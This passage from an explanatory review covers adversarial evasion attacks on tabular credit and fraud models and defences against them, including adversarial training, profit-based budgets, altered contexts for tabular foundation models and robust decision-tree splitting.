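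The attack itself also has a problem, which is easiest to see in logistic regression. An attacker who knows a linear model's weights and moves each column in the direction that lowers the predicted risk can't make any defaulter look riskier. Yet the logistic regression trained on FGSM catches 71.0% of defaulters on clean loans and 86.8% under FGSM, so the attacked records can't have come from an attack on that model. The researchers probably built them on the ordinary model and reused them, which would make this a test of transfer attacks. An attacker who adapts to the hardened model would do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

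Niewzwaag and colleagues regard the DeepFool results as better evidence of real hardening, because those changes are small and vary in size. DeepFool cut the share of defaulters that the ordinary transformer caught from 76% to 51%, while the version trained on DeepFool still caught 71%. But DeepFool moves records only just past the old model's boundary, so if these records were also reused to test the new model, a boundary slightly further out would catch many of them.

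The data may also contain a leak, because the AUC on clean loans is much higher than the 0.72 reported earlier for loans from the same lender. One possible source is the ZIP code, which Niewzwaag and colleagues kept as a column, while Simonetto and colleagues considered addresses too detailed to use. Salt-and-pepper noise is apparently the only one of the four attacks that can swap ZIP codes, and no version of any model scores above 0.879 under it. That is consistent with the ZIP code having too much predictive power, but it doesn't prove a leak. Retraining the models without the column would quickly settle whether the ZIP code is responsible.

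If there is a leak, it makes the ordinary models look more accurate and harder to fool with gradient attacks than they would be in use. The pattern between attacks may still hold. When the researchers repeated the experiment on loans from another lender, Prosper, all the models separated borrowers less well, but training on one gradient attack again protected against the other and gave little protection against salt-and-pepper noise.

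### Training against attackers who want a profit

A lender that trains against the same attack budget for every loan gives up as much accuracy to protect small loans as large ones. Kireev and colleagues instead use the utility-bounded attacker's budget, which is each record's gain minus the attacker's margin, or zero if that is negative. With a margin of $50, the budget is $217 for a $267 payment and zero for a $28 payment.

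The greedy search described earlier is too slow for training, which needs fresh attacks on thousands of records. The search needs thousands of queries to the model and can take seconds for one record. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the training attack make changes that no real attacker could make. If a new card costs $20, the attack may change the card halfway, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), for $10. They also use the lowest price in each category. The relaxed cost is never above the real one, so the training attack's range includes every record that a real attacker could afford. This lets them use PGD, which is fast, but the model is also trained against some records that can't exist and may lose accuracy unnecessarily. Because PGD needs gradients, the method works for neural networks but not for trees.

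On the IEEE-CIS payments, training with a fixed budget stopped attacks that cost less than the budget. But with a budget of $30, accuracy fell so far that leaving out the three mutable columns would have been the better choice. (The researchers didn't test their defences on TwitterBot, where removing the mutable columns costs almost nothing.)

On HomeCredit, fixed budgets did little against attackers who want a profit, and a fixed budget of $4,000 increased the attacker's average profit. Budgets based on profit worked much better. With a margin of $1 million, hardening cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy, even though only loans worth more than $1 million received any training budget. Smaller margins made the model harder to evade but less accurate.

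Kireev and colleagues recommend profit-based training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. At the same accuracy, it left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than budget-based training did, and neither method was clearly better against attackers with a fixed budget. The recommendation depends on the prices assumed for an attacker's changes. A defender who trains against a $10 budget is still very vulnerable to an attacker willing to spend $1,000.

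### Changing the context of a foundation model

A tabular foundation model gives the defender two things to harden, its weights and its context. Djilani and colleagues tried both. Fine-tuning the weights is ordinary adversarial training. The alternative, adversarial in-context learning, keeps the weights and looks for a better context *C′*:

min over *C′* of the average of [ max over *x′* of *L*(*f*(*x′*; *C′*), *y*) ].

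The method works roughly like this for a context of 10,000 past loans:

1. Divide the loans into five groups of 2,000.
2. Attack the loans in the first group, using the other 8,000 as context.
3. Put the altered loans into the context in place of the originals, with their true outcomes as labels.
4. Do the same for the other groups, so that each new attack faces a context that already contains altered loans.
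5. Reshuffle the groups and repeat, up to 20 times.

Every attack starts from the original loan, so no loan in the context is ever more than 0.3 from its real values. In the final test, attackers can move a loan up to 0.5.

The earlier simplified attention example shows why this can help. Dana's altered row had a similarity of 0.80 to a defaulted loan and 0.84 to a repaid one, which gave her a score of 0.49. Suppose the context also contains a defaulter's altered row with a similarity of 0.95 to hers. The weights on the two defaulted loans then add up to 0.68, so the lender rejects her.

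These are the robust accuracies on defaulters in the Lending Club data under CAA:

| Defence | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Fine-tuned weights, trained on CAA | 12.0% | 20.4% |
| Altered context, trained on gradient attacks only | 14.7% | 20.8% |
| Altered context, trained on CAA | 41.2% | 39.6% |

(The paper's introduction puts the starting point for TabPFNv2 at 9.9%, but its results table says 9.0%.)

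The altered context reduces accuracy very little. TabPFNv2's AUC falls from 0.712 to 0.710, and the share of good borrowers it rejects rises from about 30% to 31%. TabICL's AUC stays at 0.714. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the context matters more than the weights because these models learn each new task from it.

Robustness depends heavily on the attack used in training. When the researchers altered TabPFNv2's context with gradient attacks only, it kept a robust accuracy of 42.0% against a gradient attack but 14.7% against CAA, which adds a genetic search. A lender that tested this model only with gradient attacks would badly overestimate its robustness.

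Even with the best context, TabPFNv2 is less robust than the hardened neural networks. About a third of the defaulters it catches can still evade it, compared with a tenth for the hardened RLN. The STG version with WGAN loans is only slightly stricter than TabPFNv2, and its robust accuracy is 59.7%. These results are for direct attacks. Records built to fool an ordinary VIME network worked just as well against the undefended foundation models as direct attacks did, so the altered contexts should also be tested against such records. Djilani and colleagues prove that their method settles on a final context under certain assumptions, but the proof doesn't guarantee that this context is robust.

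### How to choose a robust split in a tree

Trees have no useful gradients, so researchers harden them by changing how training chooses a threshold. The threshold must separate the rows well after an attacker has moved the nearby ones across it, rather than only at their original values.

Suppose a lender has 100 defaulters and 100 good borrowers and is choosing between two splits. The first is at an income of $42,500, with 80 defaulters and 20 good borrowers below it. The second is at a credit utilisation of 60%, with 72 defaulters and 24 good borrowers above it. Forty of the defaulters below the income threshold could cross it by adding $1,000 to their income. Only four defaulters could cross the utilisation threshold by paying a little off their cards.

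| | Income | Credit utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 80% | 74% |
| Correct after the attack | 60% | 72% |
| Gini impurity before the attack | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gini impurity after the attack | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Gini impurity, a common score for a split, is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for each side, where *p* is the share of defaulters, averaged over the two sides and weighted by their number of rows. With equal numbers of defaulters and good borrowers, a score of 0.5 means the split separates nothing. Ordinary training picks income because its score of 0.32 is lower than credit utilisation's 0.38. Robust training compares worst-case scores and picks credit utilisation, which scores 0.40 against 0.48 for income. The lender loses six percentage points of accuracy on clean data and gains twelve under attack.

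The worst case is hard to find. If 50 rows are close enough to a threshold to cross it, the attacker can choose among 2⁵⁰ combinations of rows to move, and training has to compare thousands of thresholds. Chen and colleagues, whose ten-point example appeared earlier, check only four combinations: no rows move, all the nearby rows end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all swap sides. They score each threshold by the worst of the four. This is fast enough to build into XGBoost, but it can miss a worse combination.

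Later methods improve on the approximation or on its speed. *Treant* (2019) computes the loss under attack at each step and adds constraints so that growing the tree further can't create a better attack on rows it has already handled. This makes training slow. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) introduced GROOT, which replaces the search with a formula. The worst attack on a split's Gini impurity makes the mix of classes on its two sides as similar as possible. In the example, an attacker who could move 60 defaulters across the income threshold would leave both sides half defaulters and half good borrowers, with an impurity of exactly 0.5. GROOT calculates this point directly, so it trains in seconds to minutes, orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

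### Attack costs and calculated columns

Many robust trees are trained as if an attacker could move every column by the same amount in either direction, so they lose accuracy guarding against changes that no attacker could afford. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021) sets separate limits for raising and lowering each column's value. In a test on Twitter spam, this made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as it was against the baseline model. It also gave higher accuracy and fewer false alarms than robust training with equal limits.

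Kireev and colleagues object that such limits still apply to each column separately. If the limits let Dana add $1,000 to her income and pay $50 off her card, the tree is trained as if she can always do both, even when her total budget covers only one. Their own method accounts for a total budget but doesn't work on trees.

Attackers often can't directly set the values a model receives. A fraudster chooses the amount and time of a payment, while the model may receive the card's average spending over the past week. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (2023), by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes a training attack that addresses this. It changes only the raw entries and then recalculates everything that depends on them, so the model trains on records an attacker could actually produce.

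On real card-fraud data, hardening the model prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks. Without an attack, the hardened model performed up to 7% worse than the ordinary one. This reduction is larger than the one on the Lending Club loans, although the two studies measure performance differently. A bank that rarely faces deliberate evasion could lose more from the reduced performance than the defence saves.
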